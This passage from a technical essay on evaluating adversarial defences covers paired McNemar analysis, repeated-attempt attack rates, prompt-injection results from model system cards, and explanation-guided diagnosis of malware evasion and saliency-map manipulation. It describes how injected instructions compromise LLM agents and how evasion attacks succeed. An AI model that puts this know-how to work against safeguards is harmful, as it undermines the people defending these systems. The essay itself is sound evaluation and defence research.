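| Broken | Survives | 150 | 300 |
| Survives | Broken | 0 | 150 |
| Survives | Survives | 600 | 450 |

The two success rates can't tell these cases apart. They are compatible with any number of newly broken samples from 0 to 250.

McNemar's test is the standard significance test for paired yes-or-no results. It uses only the samples whose outcome changed. Let $b$ be the number fixed and $c$ the number newly broken. If the defence made no difference to the overall rate, a changed sample would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, so $b$ and $c$ should be about equal. The test statistic is

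$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. (When few samples changed, an exact calculation based on coin flips is better.) With fixes only, the statistic is $150^2/150 = 150$. With new failures as well, it is $150^2/450 = 50$. Both are far above the threshold, so the test confirms that ASR really fell in each case. It doesn't show whether anything got worse, and for that one has to read the cells themselves.

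The new failures make the estimate less precise. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 12.8 to 17.2 percentage points with fixes only, and 10.9 to 19.1 with new failures. The second interval is the same as for two unrelated groups of 1,000 samples each, because a sample's old result doesn't help predict its new one. The defended system breaks on 25% of the samples that used to break (100 of 400) and 25% of those that used to survive (150 of 600).

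The difference can be large for users. Suppose each sample is one customer's account and the attack is a message written to get past a spam filter. If the new filter only fixes old failures, no customer is worse off. If it also adds new failures, a quarter of the customers the old filter protected have lost that protection, and an operator who looked only at the averages would not know to warn them. The difference may not matter to an attacker who needs just one open account, since 250 remain either way.

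When there are new failures, running both filters may also help. If the operator blocked every message that either filter flagged, the attacks already tested could break at most 100 accounts, compared with 250 in the fixes-only case. However, the combination would produce more false alarms and would need to be tested with its own adaptive attack.

### When the same prompt can fail or succeed

Because a language model's output is partly random, prompt $i$ has some probability $p_i$ of a successful attack on each attempt. If attempts are independent, the expected share of prompts broken at least once in $k$ attempts is

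$$A_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big].$$

As the previous section showed, systems with the same single-attempt ASR can differ widely under repeated attempts. For example, two systems can both have a mean ASR of 10% per attempt. If every prompt in the first has a 10% chance of breaking on each attempt, its $A_{10}$ is about 65%. If one prompt in ten always breaks in the second and the rest never do, its $A_{10}$ is 10%. For a given mean, the success rate under repeated attempts is highest when every prompt has the same risk and lowest when each prompt either always breaks or never does.

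An evaluator can measure how uneven the risk is from just two figures, the rates for one attempt and for two:

$$\text{Var}(p) = 2A_1 - A_2 - A_1^2$$

The first system has $A_2 = 19\%$ and the second has $A_2 = 10\%$. The formula gives a variance of 0 for the first and 0.09 for the second, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 30 percentage points for the second.

Randomness also affects how one should read the four cells. Suppose an evaluator runs the first system once on each of 1,000 prompts, then repeats the run without changing anything. On average, 90 attacks that succeeded in the first run will fail in the second, and 90 that failed will succeed. These changes look like fixes and new failures caused by a defence, even though no defence was added.

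The case with 150 new failures has the same problem. If every prompt had a 40% chance of breaking without the defence and a 25% chance with it, one run of each system would produce, on average, $1{,}000 \times 0.4 \times 0.75 = 300$ apparent fixes and $1{,}000 \times 0.6 \times 0.25 = 150$ apparent new failures. These are the numbers in the table, even though the defence would have made every prompt safer. For a deterministic classifier with a reliable attack, the same table would mean that 150 samples had become vulnerable.

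Running each prompt many times on both systems can show whether the defence made particular prompts worse. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 40% risk and a 25% risk on one prompt, each system needs roughly 150 attempts. A check that needs fewer runs is to run the undefended system twice and count how many outcomes change by chance. If the defence changes no more outcomes in the harmful direction than a second undefended run does, the new failures are weak evidence that the defence made particular prompts worse.

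### Repeated attempts in published figures

Some developers now publish attack success rates over repeated attempts, mainly for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads during a task. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every target had the same risk and attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred.

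Unequal risk could explain the shortfall. If 37% of targets never broke and the other 63% each had a 7.5% chance of breaking on every attempt, the success rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly the published numbers. Other distributions would fit too. Similarity between attempts could also explain the shortfall, because a hundred variations on one idea may amount to far fewer independent attempts.

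Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives more detail, reporting both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model.) The table below shows the results without additional safeguards and with "extended thinking", in which the model reasons at length before acting. The last column, calculated for comparison, shows the expected number of scenarios with at least one success if all scenarios had the same risk and attempts were independent.

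| Type of task | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Expected with equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 |

The successes are much more concentrated than they would be if every scenario were equally risky. The clearest case is computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface. The attack succeeded in 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%), and all 15 successes were in one of the fourteen scenarios. It therefore worked about 7.5% of the time in that scenario and never in the others, so the average doesn't describe any of them well.

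A scenario can still be vulnerable after 200 failed attempts. If each attempt has a 1.5% chance of success, 200 independent attempts will all fail about 5% of the time.

The attempts weren't independent either. For coding and computer use, Anthropic used Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that improves its attacks based on what has worked. The computer-use attacker trained on the test scenarios. The coding attacker trained on the same scenarios but against earlier models, and Anthropic then transferred it to Opus 5. An attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might do better.

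The prompt-injection results don't identify which scenarios broke or give a success rate for each scenario. In computer use, Opus 5 broke on exactly one scenario in each of the four configurations, with and without thinking and with and without safeguards, but the totals don't show whether it was the same one each time. If it was, there is one persistent weakness to fix; otherwise, the settings may have changed which scenario the model was vulnerable to.

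The card also gives results on a separate benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate rose from 3.1% to 20.0%. It would have reached about 38% if each attempt had an independent 3.1% chance of success. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had safeguards, so the comparison between companies isn't quite like for like.

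A single figure for repeated attempts is harder to interpret. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in Gray Swan's tracker, attackers compromised models between 2.3% and 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks. The 2.3% might mean that about one target in 43 always breaks and the others never do, or that every target has about a 0.16% chance of breaking per attempt, in which case roughly 27% would break within 200 attempts.

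Counting a prompt as broken if any of many attempts succeeds also magnifies judge error. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts as successes, independently each time, would mark 87% of safe prompts as broken after 200 attempts. For its browser tests, Anthropic uses a program instead of a language-model judge to check whether the injected action took place.

### Does vulnerability move?

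Published totals rarely let a reader fill in all four cells of the before-and-after table, but they can limit the possible values. If more scenarios break after a change than before it, the number of newly broken scenarios is at least the difference between the two totals.

Anthropic's figures for another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, contain a possible example. The defence uses "probes" to inspect text before the model processes it and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. With the probes on, the share of coding attempts that succeeded fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. At least three scenarios therefore broke only with the probes on.

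Chance could easily account for this. Even if those three were the only scenarios to change, an exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.25. A scenario with a 0.5% risk per attempt breaks in about 63% of 200-attempt runs, so it will often change category between runs when nothing else has changed. A filter that only inspects and flags text also seems unlikely to help an attacker.

For Opus 5, the coding totals are more informative. The probes cut the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4, so at most four can be new failures. The p-value is 0.004 if none are new and 0.049 if all four are. Assuming the 40 scenarios are independent, the improvement is significant at the 5% level whichever scenarios changed.

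Larger shifts appear between types of task. Anthropic tested the older Claude Opus 4.8 with and without extended thinking, in each case without additional safeguards:

| Type of task | Successful attempts, without → with thinking | Scenarios broken, without → with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 17.44% → 7.03% | 38 → 23 of 40 |
| Browser use | 17.8% → 31.5% | 60 → 81 of 129 |

With thinking on, ASR was much lower in coding but much higher in browser use, where attacks succeeded in at least 21 scenarios only with thinking on. Thinking isn't a defence, and the two tests used different attackers and numbers of attempts. But an evaluator who had tested only coding would have credited thinking with cutting ASR by more than half and missed the opposite result in browser use.

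Attack success rates for a single model can vary widely between types of task. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface with extended thinking, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, which safeguards reduced to 57.1%. An overall average would depend mostly on how many tasks of each type the evaluator included.

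The same applies to the classes a classifier predicts. Carlini and colleagues note that the defender of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. Suppose the 1,000 samples from earlier are 500 malicious and 500 benign programs, and the attack initially succeeds on 200 of each. After a defence makes the detector more likely to label programs benign, the attack might succeed on 225 malicious programs and 25 benign ones. Overall ASR falls from 40% to 25%, as before, but ASR on malware rises from 40% to 45%. The evaluator would catch this by reporting ASR for each class.

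### Why did a sample survive?

Even complete paired results show only which samples a defence saved, not why. For example, TriShieldRAG fixed at least 78 of the 100 Natural Questions queries under the non-adaptive attack, but a four-cell table would not show that those fixes depended on how the false documents were formatted.

Comparing two attacks on the same defended model, sample by sample, can still narrow the possibilities. Carlini and colleagues expect very few samples on which a gradient-free attack succeeds and a gradient-based attack fails, because the gradient-based attack has more information. If there are many such samples, gradient masking is a likely cause. They advise checking whether those samples have anything in common.

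For defences that rely on randomness, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random choices and attacking again. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. If it succeeds, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually and check that the attack success rate falls.

An evaluator could also use the four cells to average explanation consistency separately for the samples that the defence fixed and those that resisted the attack with or without it. If explanations were steady only in the second group, the overall average would mostly reflect samples that never needed the defence. Steady explanations in the first group would be more relevant to the robustness claim, though masked gradients can produce those too, as in the rounding example.

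With a language model, the evaluator should rerun the prompts that appear fixed before trying to explain the improvement. In the example where every prompt had a 10% risk, 90 prompts appeared fixed in the second run although the system had not changed, so any explanation other than chance would be wrong.

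## Do successful attacks work through the features the attacker changed?

Per-sample records show which attacks succeeded, but not which of the attacker's changes were responsible. Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, argue that the overall evasion rate, as malware researchers often call ASR, hides this. An attack may succeed even though most of its changes pushed the model towards the right answer, and they think counting it as a plain success overstates how good the attack is. They propose comparing the features the attacker changed with an explanation of the model's output on the altered input.

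### Four measures

LIME and SHAP give each feature a signed weight for each class. A positive weight means that the feature pushes the model towards the class, and a negative weight means that it pushes away. Let $P(x')$ be the number of features the attacker changed to produce $x'$. Among those features, let $\text{pos}(x',y)$ be the number with a positive weight for class $y$ and $\text{neg}(x',y)$ the number with a negative one. With $k$ classes, the per-sample perturbation precision is

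$$PSPP(x') = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{y \ne y_{\text{true}}}\frac{\text{pos}(x',y)}{P(x')} + \frac{\text{neg}(x',y_{\text{true}})}{P(x')}\right).$$

The first term is the share of changes that push towards a wrong class, averaged over all the wrong classes. The second is the share that push away from the true class. The per-sample perturbation error is the share of changes that push towards the true class, against the attacker's interest:

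$$PSPE(x') = \frac{\text{pos}(x',y_{\text{true}})}{P(x')}$$

Two more measures summarise the whole set of attacked samples, $X'$. The high-correlation rate is the share of samples that fool the model $f$ and have precision above a threshold $\tau$, which Amich and Eshete set at 0.5. The average perturbation error is the mean of the per-sample errors.

$$HCR = \frac{\big|\{x' \in X' : PSPP(x') > \tau,\ f(x') \ne y_{\text{true}}\}\big|}{|X'|} \qquad APE = \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{x' \in X'} PSPE(x')$$

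With two classes, pushing away from one means pushing towards the other, so precision is the share of changes that push towards the wrong class. Suppose a detector flags a program as malware when its score is above 0, and a malicious program scores 3. The attacker changes ten features. Four of the changes lower the score by 1.5 each, five raise it by 0.4 each, and one has no effect. The score falls by $6 - 2 = 4$, to −1, so the detector no longer flags the program. If the explainer gets every sign right, precision is 0.4 and error is 0.5. The attack succeeded, but it doesn't count as highly correlated because the measures ignore the size of each change.

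### Eight models, three datasets

Amich and Eshete trained or obtained eight classifiers. Five used CuckooTrace, a collection of 40,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious. Each program has 1,549 yes-or-no features that record what it did when run in a sandbox, such as the system functions it called. Two more classifiers used EMBER, a benchmark with 2,351 features read from program files without running them. The eighth classified handwritten digits from MNIST.

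The attacker knew the features but not the model. On malware, the attack changed features step by step until the detector classified the sample as benign. It could only add CuckooTrace features and had to keep EMBER features within their allowed ranges. On MNIST, it added random noise only to the background. Amich and Eshete then used LIME to explain the malware detectors' outputs and SHAP to explain the digit classifier's.

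| Dataset | Model | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack | High-correlation rate | Average perturbation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuckooTrace | Neural network | 96% | 6.1% | 34.6% | 33.0% |
| CuckooTrace | Logistic regression | 95% | 21.8% | 35.0% | 38.9% |
| CuckooTrace | Random forest | 96% | 18.6% | 36.1% | 60.7% |
| CuckooTrace | Decision tree | 96% | 7.8% | 66.9% | 37.9% |
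| CuckooTrace | Extra trees | 96% | 16.3% | 33.4% | 54.6% |
| EMBER | LightGBM (boosted trees) | 97.3% | 56.1% | 95.0% | 7.5% |
| EMBER | Neural network | 93% | 12.1% | 96.7% | 4.9% |
| MNIST | Neural network | 99.4% | 33.1% | 44.3% | 49.4% |

The high-correlation rate averages 55% across the eight models, and the average perturbation error is 36%. Amich and Eshete conclude that almost half of the attacked samples are only weakly linked to the changes that produced them.

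The averages combine very different results from different datasets. On CuckooTrace, the mean high-correlation rate is 41% and the mean error is 45%, compared with 96% and 6% on EMBER. Amich and Eshete suggest that features read from the file are more sensitive to changes than features recorded at run time. But the datasets also differ in whether features are yes-or-no or numeric, and in which changes the attack could make, so the experiment can't isolate the reason.

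### Do the figures fit the formula?

LightGBM's reported high-correlation rate of 95.03% is hard to reconcile with its accuracy. The formula counts only samples that fool the model and divides by all attacked samples, so the rate can't exceed the share of samples that fooled the model. LightGBM still classified 56.06% correctly under attack, so its rate can be at most 43.94%. The other EMBER model's rate is also too high, at 96.72% against a maximum of 87.92%.

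One possible explanation is that the accuracy figure includes benign programs, which the attacker had no reason to alter. If half of LightGBM's test files were benign and it classified all of them correctly, the attack would have fooled it on about 88% of the malware, which is still below 95%. The neural network's 12% accuracy is also too low for its test set to have included many untouched benign files.

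Amich and Eshete may instead have divided by the successful attacks alone, or also counted failed attacks with high precision. The published conference version has the same formula and figures, so the question remains open. The answer affects the conclusion. Under the printed formula, the samples outside the high-correlation rate also include failed attacks, so "almost half" can't be read as a share of successful evasions. If the MNIST figure follows the formula, for example, 44% of all attacked images are highly correlated, which is 66% of the successful attacks.

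The 0.5 threshold also needs a comparison with chance. Suppose an attack changes ten features and the explainer assigns their signs by coin flips. Precision will exceed 0.5 in 38% of cases and be at least 0.5 in 62%. Both figures are relevant because Amich and Eshete's text includes samples at exactly 0.5, but their formula excludes them. Four of the five CuckooTrace rates lie between 33% and 36%. Without the number of changes per sample and a random baseline, readers can't tell whether those rates reflect a weak association or none.

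The same threshold is stricter on MNIST, where each image has nine wrong classes. A change that pushes a 9 towards an 8 and away from every other digit is ideal for the attacker, but its precision is only $\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{9}+1\right) \approx 0.56$ because it pushes towards just one of the nine wrong classes.

Noise in the explainer matters more for the signs of feature weights than for their sizes. Amich and Eshete ran SHAP 100 times on the same MNIST image and found that the weights differed by about 1% on average. Even very little noise can change the sign of a weight close to zero, and a tiny weight counts as much as a huge one. They partly blame explainer noise for an odd result on CuckooTrace, where some attacks with a precision above 0.5 failed. A simpler possible explanation is that most of the changes moved the model's output in the right direction, but not far enough.

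Some explainers can get a sign wrong without any noise. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, study the version of SHAP that replaces absent features with values that usually accompany the present ones. Suppose a model computes its score $g(B)$ from feature $B$ alone and ignores feature $R$. They prove that $R$ still receives

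$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[g(B) \mid R = r] - \mathbb{E}[g(B)]\big).$$

If the average score is 0.5 overall but 0.7 among files with the same value of $R$, then $R$ gets +0.1. In a different collection of files, where the second average is 0.3, $R$ gets −0.1. The model is the same in both cases, and an attacker who changed $R$ would not change its score. Amich and Eshete used LIME on malware, so the proof doesn't apply directly to their figures, but it would apply if someone repeated their sign counts with this version of SHAP.

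### Undoing the changes

A more basic problem with the inference is that low precision can't mean that something other than the attacker's changes caused the error. If a deterministic model classified the clean input correctly and the attacked input wrongly, the changes must be responsible, because nothing else differs between the two inputs. At most, low precision means that some changes were useless or counterproductive, and an attribution at the attacked input doesn't measure even that reliably.

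The linear model from the first section, with score $2a + b$ and threshold 1, shows why. The successful attack moved the input from $(1, 1)$ to $(0.3, 0.3)$, where the SHAP attributions with a baseline of zero are $(0.6, 0.3)$. Both are positive, so both features count as pushing towards the true class. Precision is therefore 0 and error is 1, the worst possible values, even though the changes to $a$ and $b$ lowered the score by 1.4 and 0.7 respectively.

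The attribution compares each feature with the baseline rather than the clean input, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of the attacker's changes. Reverting each change does. Restoring $a$ to 1 raises the score from 0.9 to 2.3, and restoring $b$ raises it to 1.6. Either restoration alone undoes the attack. SHAP gives matching results if the clean input is the baseline. The attributions become $(-1.4, -0.7)$, precision rises to 1 and error falls to 0.

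How far this undermines the published figures probably depends on the dataset. Amich and Eshete describe LIME as setting random features to zero. On CuckooTrace, the attacker only turns zeros into ones, so setting an added feature to zero restores its clean value, and the LIME weight should be closer to the effect of reverting that feature. But LIME also sets features to zero that the attacker never changed, so the weight reflects many programs besides the clean and the attacked one. On EMBER, setting a changed feature to zero often doesn't restore its clean value.

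Reverting changes one at a time isn't enough when they interact. Suppose a detector outputs "benign" if either of two features is present, and the attacker adds both. Removing one leaves the other in place, so each change looks irrelevant, but removing both restores the correct output. If the detector instead requires both features, removing either one undoes the attack, so each change appears fully responsible. An evaluator has to revert changes in combination to find out how they interact. Ten changes give only 1,024 combinations, which a typical malware classifier can score quickly. With thousands of pixels, the evaluator has to group them or sample the combinations.

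Several researchers have studied attacks by undoing the attacker's changes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, divided images into small squares and removed the attacker's noise from one square at a time. They recorded how much the true class's score rose and how much the score of the attacker's chosen class fell. Across 5,000 attacked images, squares with more noise tended to affect these scores more, but this tendency was weaker for an attack that alters every pixel. Their measure replaces negative effects with a small positive number, so it discards the counterproductive changes that Amich and Eshete wanted to count.

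In *MAB-Malware*, Song, Li and colleagues (2020) took malware that had evaded a detector and removed the modifications that the evasion didn't need. Usually only one or two were essential. This supports part of Amich and Eshete's case, since it shows that a successful attack can include many unnecessary changes. However, the result can depend on the order of removal. In the example where either feature is enough, the procedure would remove whichever it tested first and count the other as essential.

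Song and colleagues revert whole modifications to a file, whereas Amich and Eshete analyse individual features. The difference matters because a single edit can change a file's size, byte counts and section data together, so restoring just one of those numbers may describe a file that nobody could build. *REPLICANT* (2026), which trains an attacker against Android malware detectors, discusses the same difficulty for attackers, who must insert real code to add a feature and may break the malware by removing one. Amich and Eshete worked only with lists of features and chose their attacks partly for convenience. Their error rates may therefore be weak evidence about attackers who must produce working programs and choose each edit carefully.

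### Choosing changes from explanations

Amich and Eshete's second experiment gives better evidence that the explanations contain useful information. They explained each clean input and then changed only the features that pushed towards the true class. Average accuracy under attack fell from 21% to 8%, and accuracy reached zero on four of the five CuckooTrace models. An explainer that returned noise would be unlikely to help an attacker this much.

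The high-correlation rate also rose, from 55% to 81% on average, and the average perturbation error fell from 36% to 16%. Those gains are weaker evidence because the same explainer was used to choose the features and then to evaluate the choices. Every guided attack on the random forest succeeded, yet the error was still 51%, which means that, according to LIME, about half of the changes worked against the attacks.

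### From attacks to defences

Amich and Eshete did not compare any of the eight models with and without a defence, so their study diagnoses attacks. They call the random forest the most robust model at the feature level because over 60% of the changes pushed it towards the right answer. But its accuracy was 18.6% under the first attack and zero under the guided one. LightGBM had the highest accuracy under the first attack, 56%, with a perturbation error of only 7.5%. A high perturbation error may just mean that the attacker chose poor changes.

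To judge a defence this way, an evaluator would need to run the same analysis with and without it. The evaluator could give both versions of the model the same attacked inputs and measure how much each reversal changes the score. Scores are better than labels here because an input that the model still classifies correctly has no wrong label to undo. The rounding "defence" from the second section would fail this test. It blocks the gradient attack, but on the old attacked input $(0.3, 0.3)$, restoring $a$ or $b$ still raises the score by 1.4 or 0.7 respectively, the same as without the defence. A defence that halved the model's weight on $a$ would reduce the 1.4 to 0.7. The evaluator would then need a new adaptive attack, which would probably change other features.

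Later work partly addresses this question. Amich and Eshete's *EG-Booster* (2021) uses explanations to strengthen evasion attacks. Two studies of security classifiers compare explanations across adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) tracks attack success rate, robust accuracy and the most frequent explanations over 15 rounds of retraining, during which the commands a program executes became steadily more important. *Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells* (2024) examines detectors for commands that give an intruder remote control of a machine. After adversarial training, the SHAP importance of "10", a common piece of an IP address, fell from 0.88 to 0.44, which is encouraging because an intruder can easily use a different address. Both studies show that feature importance shifted, but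 neither reverts the attacker's changes to measure how much each one still affects the output.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) come closest to the full test in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked image classifiers with and without adversarial training, then applied different subsets of the noise to the clean image and measured how the scores changed. They used these measurements to group pixels whose noise interacted strongly. They then removed the noise from one group at a time to see whether it had mainly lowered the true class's score or raised the score of the attacker's target class.

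Adversarial training had the same effect in all six combinations of three network sizes and two datasets. The share of groups lying mainly on the object rather than the background rose from 56–69% to 79–90%. The share that mainly lowered the true class's score rose from 32–63% to 48–83%. The attack therefore relied more on noise over the object and on weakening the evidence for the right answer to fool the adversarially trained networks.

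This is evidence that adversarial training changed what the attack had to exploit, which a lower ASR alone wouldn't show. But Wang and colleagues generated new noise for each network, so the comparison reflects changes in both the model and the attack. They also don't pair the shares with attack success rates for the same images. A brief search found no study that reverts the same changes on the same samples with and without a defence and also reports the success rate.

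## Do more robust image classifiers give steadier explanations?

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that adversarial training changes what an attack has to exploit, so it may also make an image classifier's explanations steadier. If it did so reliably, the steadiness of explanations would be some evidence of whether a defence works. Researchers disagree about whether more robust classifiers give steadier explanations, partly because they measure steadiness in different ways.

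### Changing the explanation but not the label

For images, an explanation is usually a saliency map, which shows each pixel's attribution as a colour or brightness. In 2019, Ghorbani and two co-authors found that changes too small to see can drastically distort a saliency map without changing the prediction, as described in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) mentions an attack that made the map spell out "This explanation is manipulated".

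*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* writes the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\delta}\ \text{Dist}\big(I(x), I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x) = \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta),\ \ \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

$I(x)$ is the saliency map, and Dist is any measure of how much two maps differ. The first condition keeps the predicted class the same, and the second limits the size of the change. (Someone who controls the model could instead build it to give false explanations, but here the attacker can only change the input.)

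Such attacks are possible because a gradient map records slopes, and a slope can change sharply where the output hardly changes. Suppose we add a tiny ripple to the linear model from the first section, so that its score is $2a + b + 0.02\sin(100(b-1))$, with the threshold still at 1. At $(1, 1)$ the score is 3 and the gradient saliency is $(2, 3)$. Raising $b$ by 0.0314 moves the score only to 3.03, but the saliency becomes $(2, -1)$, so feature $b$, which was the most important, now appears to count against the answer.

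This model still resists label attacks almost as well as the original. The ripple never shifts the score by more than 0.02, so an attacker with a budget of 0.6 per feature can't push the score below 1.18. Steady saliency doesn't guarantee a robust label either, as the original linear model showed, but training might still tend to produce both.

### Why they might go together

For a small budget $\varepsilon$ per pixel, the worst-case loss is roughly

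$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)\|_1,$$

where the last factor is the sum of the absolute slopes. Training on attacked inputs therefore tends to shrink the gradients. If they are small everywhere near an image, they can't change much in absolute terms. They could still change a lot relative to their own size, though, and a map rescaled for display would then look as unsteady as before. (The argument doesn't carry over to tree models, whose outputs are step functions, so attribution drift there needs separate evidence.)

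Chen and colleagues argue in the other direction, from steady explanations to stable predictions. If the explanation is the gradient, and it changes by at most $\kappa$ per unit of distance, then

$$\|f(x') - f(x)\| \le \|\nabla f(x)\|\,\|x'-x\| + \frac{\kappa}{2}\|x'-x\|^2.$$

Steadier explanations mean a smaller $\kappa$, which reduces the second term. But the first term can be large enough on its own to flip the label, as in the linear model, where $\kappa$ is zero and the attack still succeeds.

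Some experiments also support a link. *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* cites three earlier studies in which networks that resisted explanation attacks also tended to resist label attacks. The paper then challenges that conclusion with two sets of its own experiments.

### Adversarial training at seven strengths

In the first set, they trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable strength $\alpha$:

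$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sc}}(f(x), y) + \alpha\,\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, to penalise the network for changing its output under attack. When $\alpha = 0$, the loss is the same as in ordinary training.

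They then ran the explanation attack mentioned in the first section, which alters a victim image $x_v$ to bring its map closer to that of a target image $x_t$. The attack minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_e = \|I(x_v+\delta) - I(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

This attack does not require the label to stay the same. The researchers sorted the images into ten clusters, took 15 from each, and used all 22,350 ordered pairs of victim and target. The explanation map is made of gradients, so the attacker must compute gradients of gradients. These are zero almost everywhere in networks that use ReLU, a common piecewise linear function, so the researchers replaced it with a smooth one. Otherwise, masked gradients could have made the explanations look robust.

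They recorded the explanation loss at the start of the attack, when only random noise had been added to the victim, and again at the end. They treat a high final loss as a sign of robust explanations, because the attacker ended up far from the target. The losses below are in units of $10^{-7}$, and the last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Accuracy under label attack | Starting loss | Final loss | Attack's gain | Gain as share of starting loss |
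|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00% | 10.375 | 6.206 | 4.169 | 40.2% |
| 0.5 | 23.57% | 16.635 | 10.640 | 5.995 | 36.0% |
| 1 | 28.31% | 17.271 | 10.946 | 6.325 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 31.77% | 17.290 | 10.965 | 6.325 | 36.6% |
| 4 | 33.28% | 18.004 | 11.293 | 6.711 | 37.3% |
| 5 | 33.98% | 18.278 | 11.469 | 6.809 | 37.3% |
| 10 | 34.87% | 18.643 | 11.592 | 7.051 | 37.8% |

The researchers don't attribute the higher final loss at larger $\alpha$ to better classification robustness. The final loss nearly doubles as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 10, which suggests that classification and explanation robustness rise together, but the starting loss rises too, and the attack reduces the loss by 7.051 at $\alpha = 10$, compared with 4.169 at $\alpha = 0$. As a share of the starting loss, the reduction is nearly the same, at 40% for $\alpha = 0$ and 38% for $\alpha = 10$.

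All of that small improvement comes from going from no adversarial training to a little. Between strengths 0.5 and 10, accuracy under attack rises by 11 points, but the relative gain gets slightly worse. The table has no error bars, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

The starting loss, before any attack, probably rises because adversarial training concentrates the maps on fewer pixels, and concentrated maps tend to be further apart. The researchers observed this concentration in adversarially trained networks. If two maps each divide a total credit of 1 equally among 100 pixels, with no pixels in common, the squared distance between them is 0.02. If each map uses only 10 pixels, the squared distance is 0.2.

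Relative gain at least partly corrects for this, so it is the better guide here, but it doesn't measure how far a map moved from its own clean version.

### Changing one kind of robustness alone

The second set of experiments used SEP, short for Separate Explanation Robustness via PGD (projected gradient descent). SEP adds a term to adversarial training that acts directly on the explanations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sc}}(f(x_{\text{adv}}), y) + \lambda\,\|I(x+\zeta) - I(x)\|_2^2$$

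Here $\zeta$ is random noise. A positive $\lambda$ trains the map to stay the same when noise is added, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it for changing. The explainer was gradient × input, which multiplies each slope by the pixel's value. These are the results for ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under label attack | Starting loss | Final loss | Relative gain |
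|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.32% | 0.00% | 13.982 | 6.130 | 56% |
| Adversarial | 67.22% | 29.09% | 31.959 | 21.879 | 32% |
| Adversarial, $\lambda > 0$ | 66.68% | 29.69% | 11.962 | 7.958 | 33% |
| Adversarial, $\lambda < 0$ | 39.17% | 29.32% | 70.159 | 36.276 | 48% |

The last three networks resist label attacks about equally well, but their final explanation losses range from 8 to 36. The researchers conclude that a positive $\lambda$ lowers explanation robustness and a negative $\lambda$ raises it, without changing classification robustness.

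The direction of the effect is doubtful. The ranking reverses on relative gain, because the attack closed 33% of the distance with a positive $\lambda$ and 48% with a negative one. The main results include ten such comparisons, across five datasets and two kinds of network. The final loss favours the negative $\lambda$ in all ten, but relative gain favours the negative $\lambda$ in five and the positive $\lambda$ in the other five.

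It would also be odd if training an explanation map to stay stable made it easier to manipulate. The researchers confirmed that a positive $\lambda$ flattened the explanation loss around each image, as intended. They propose that explanation robustness comes from a large starting distance, not from flatness. A simpler reading is that the final loss mostly reflects how different the two images' maps were at the start.

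Whichever measure is used, though, two networks with nearly the same accuracy under attack had quite different explanation results. The gap in final loss also appeared when the researchers tested these networks with plain gradients and with integrated gradients, a method that averages the slopes along a path from a baseline to the image. Neither explainer was used in training, although both use the same underlying gradients.

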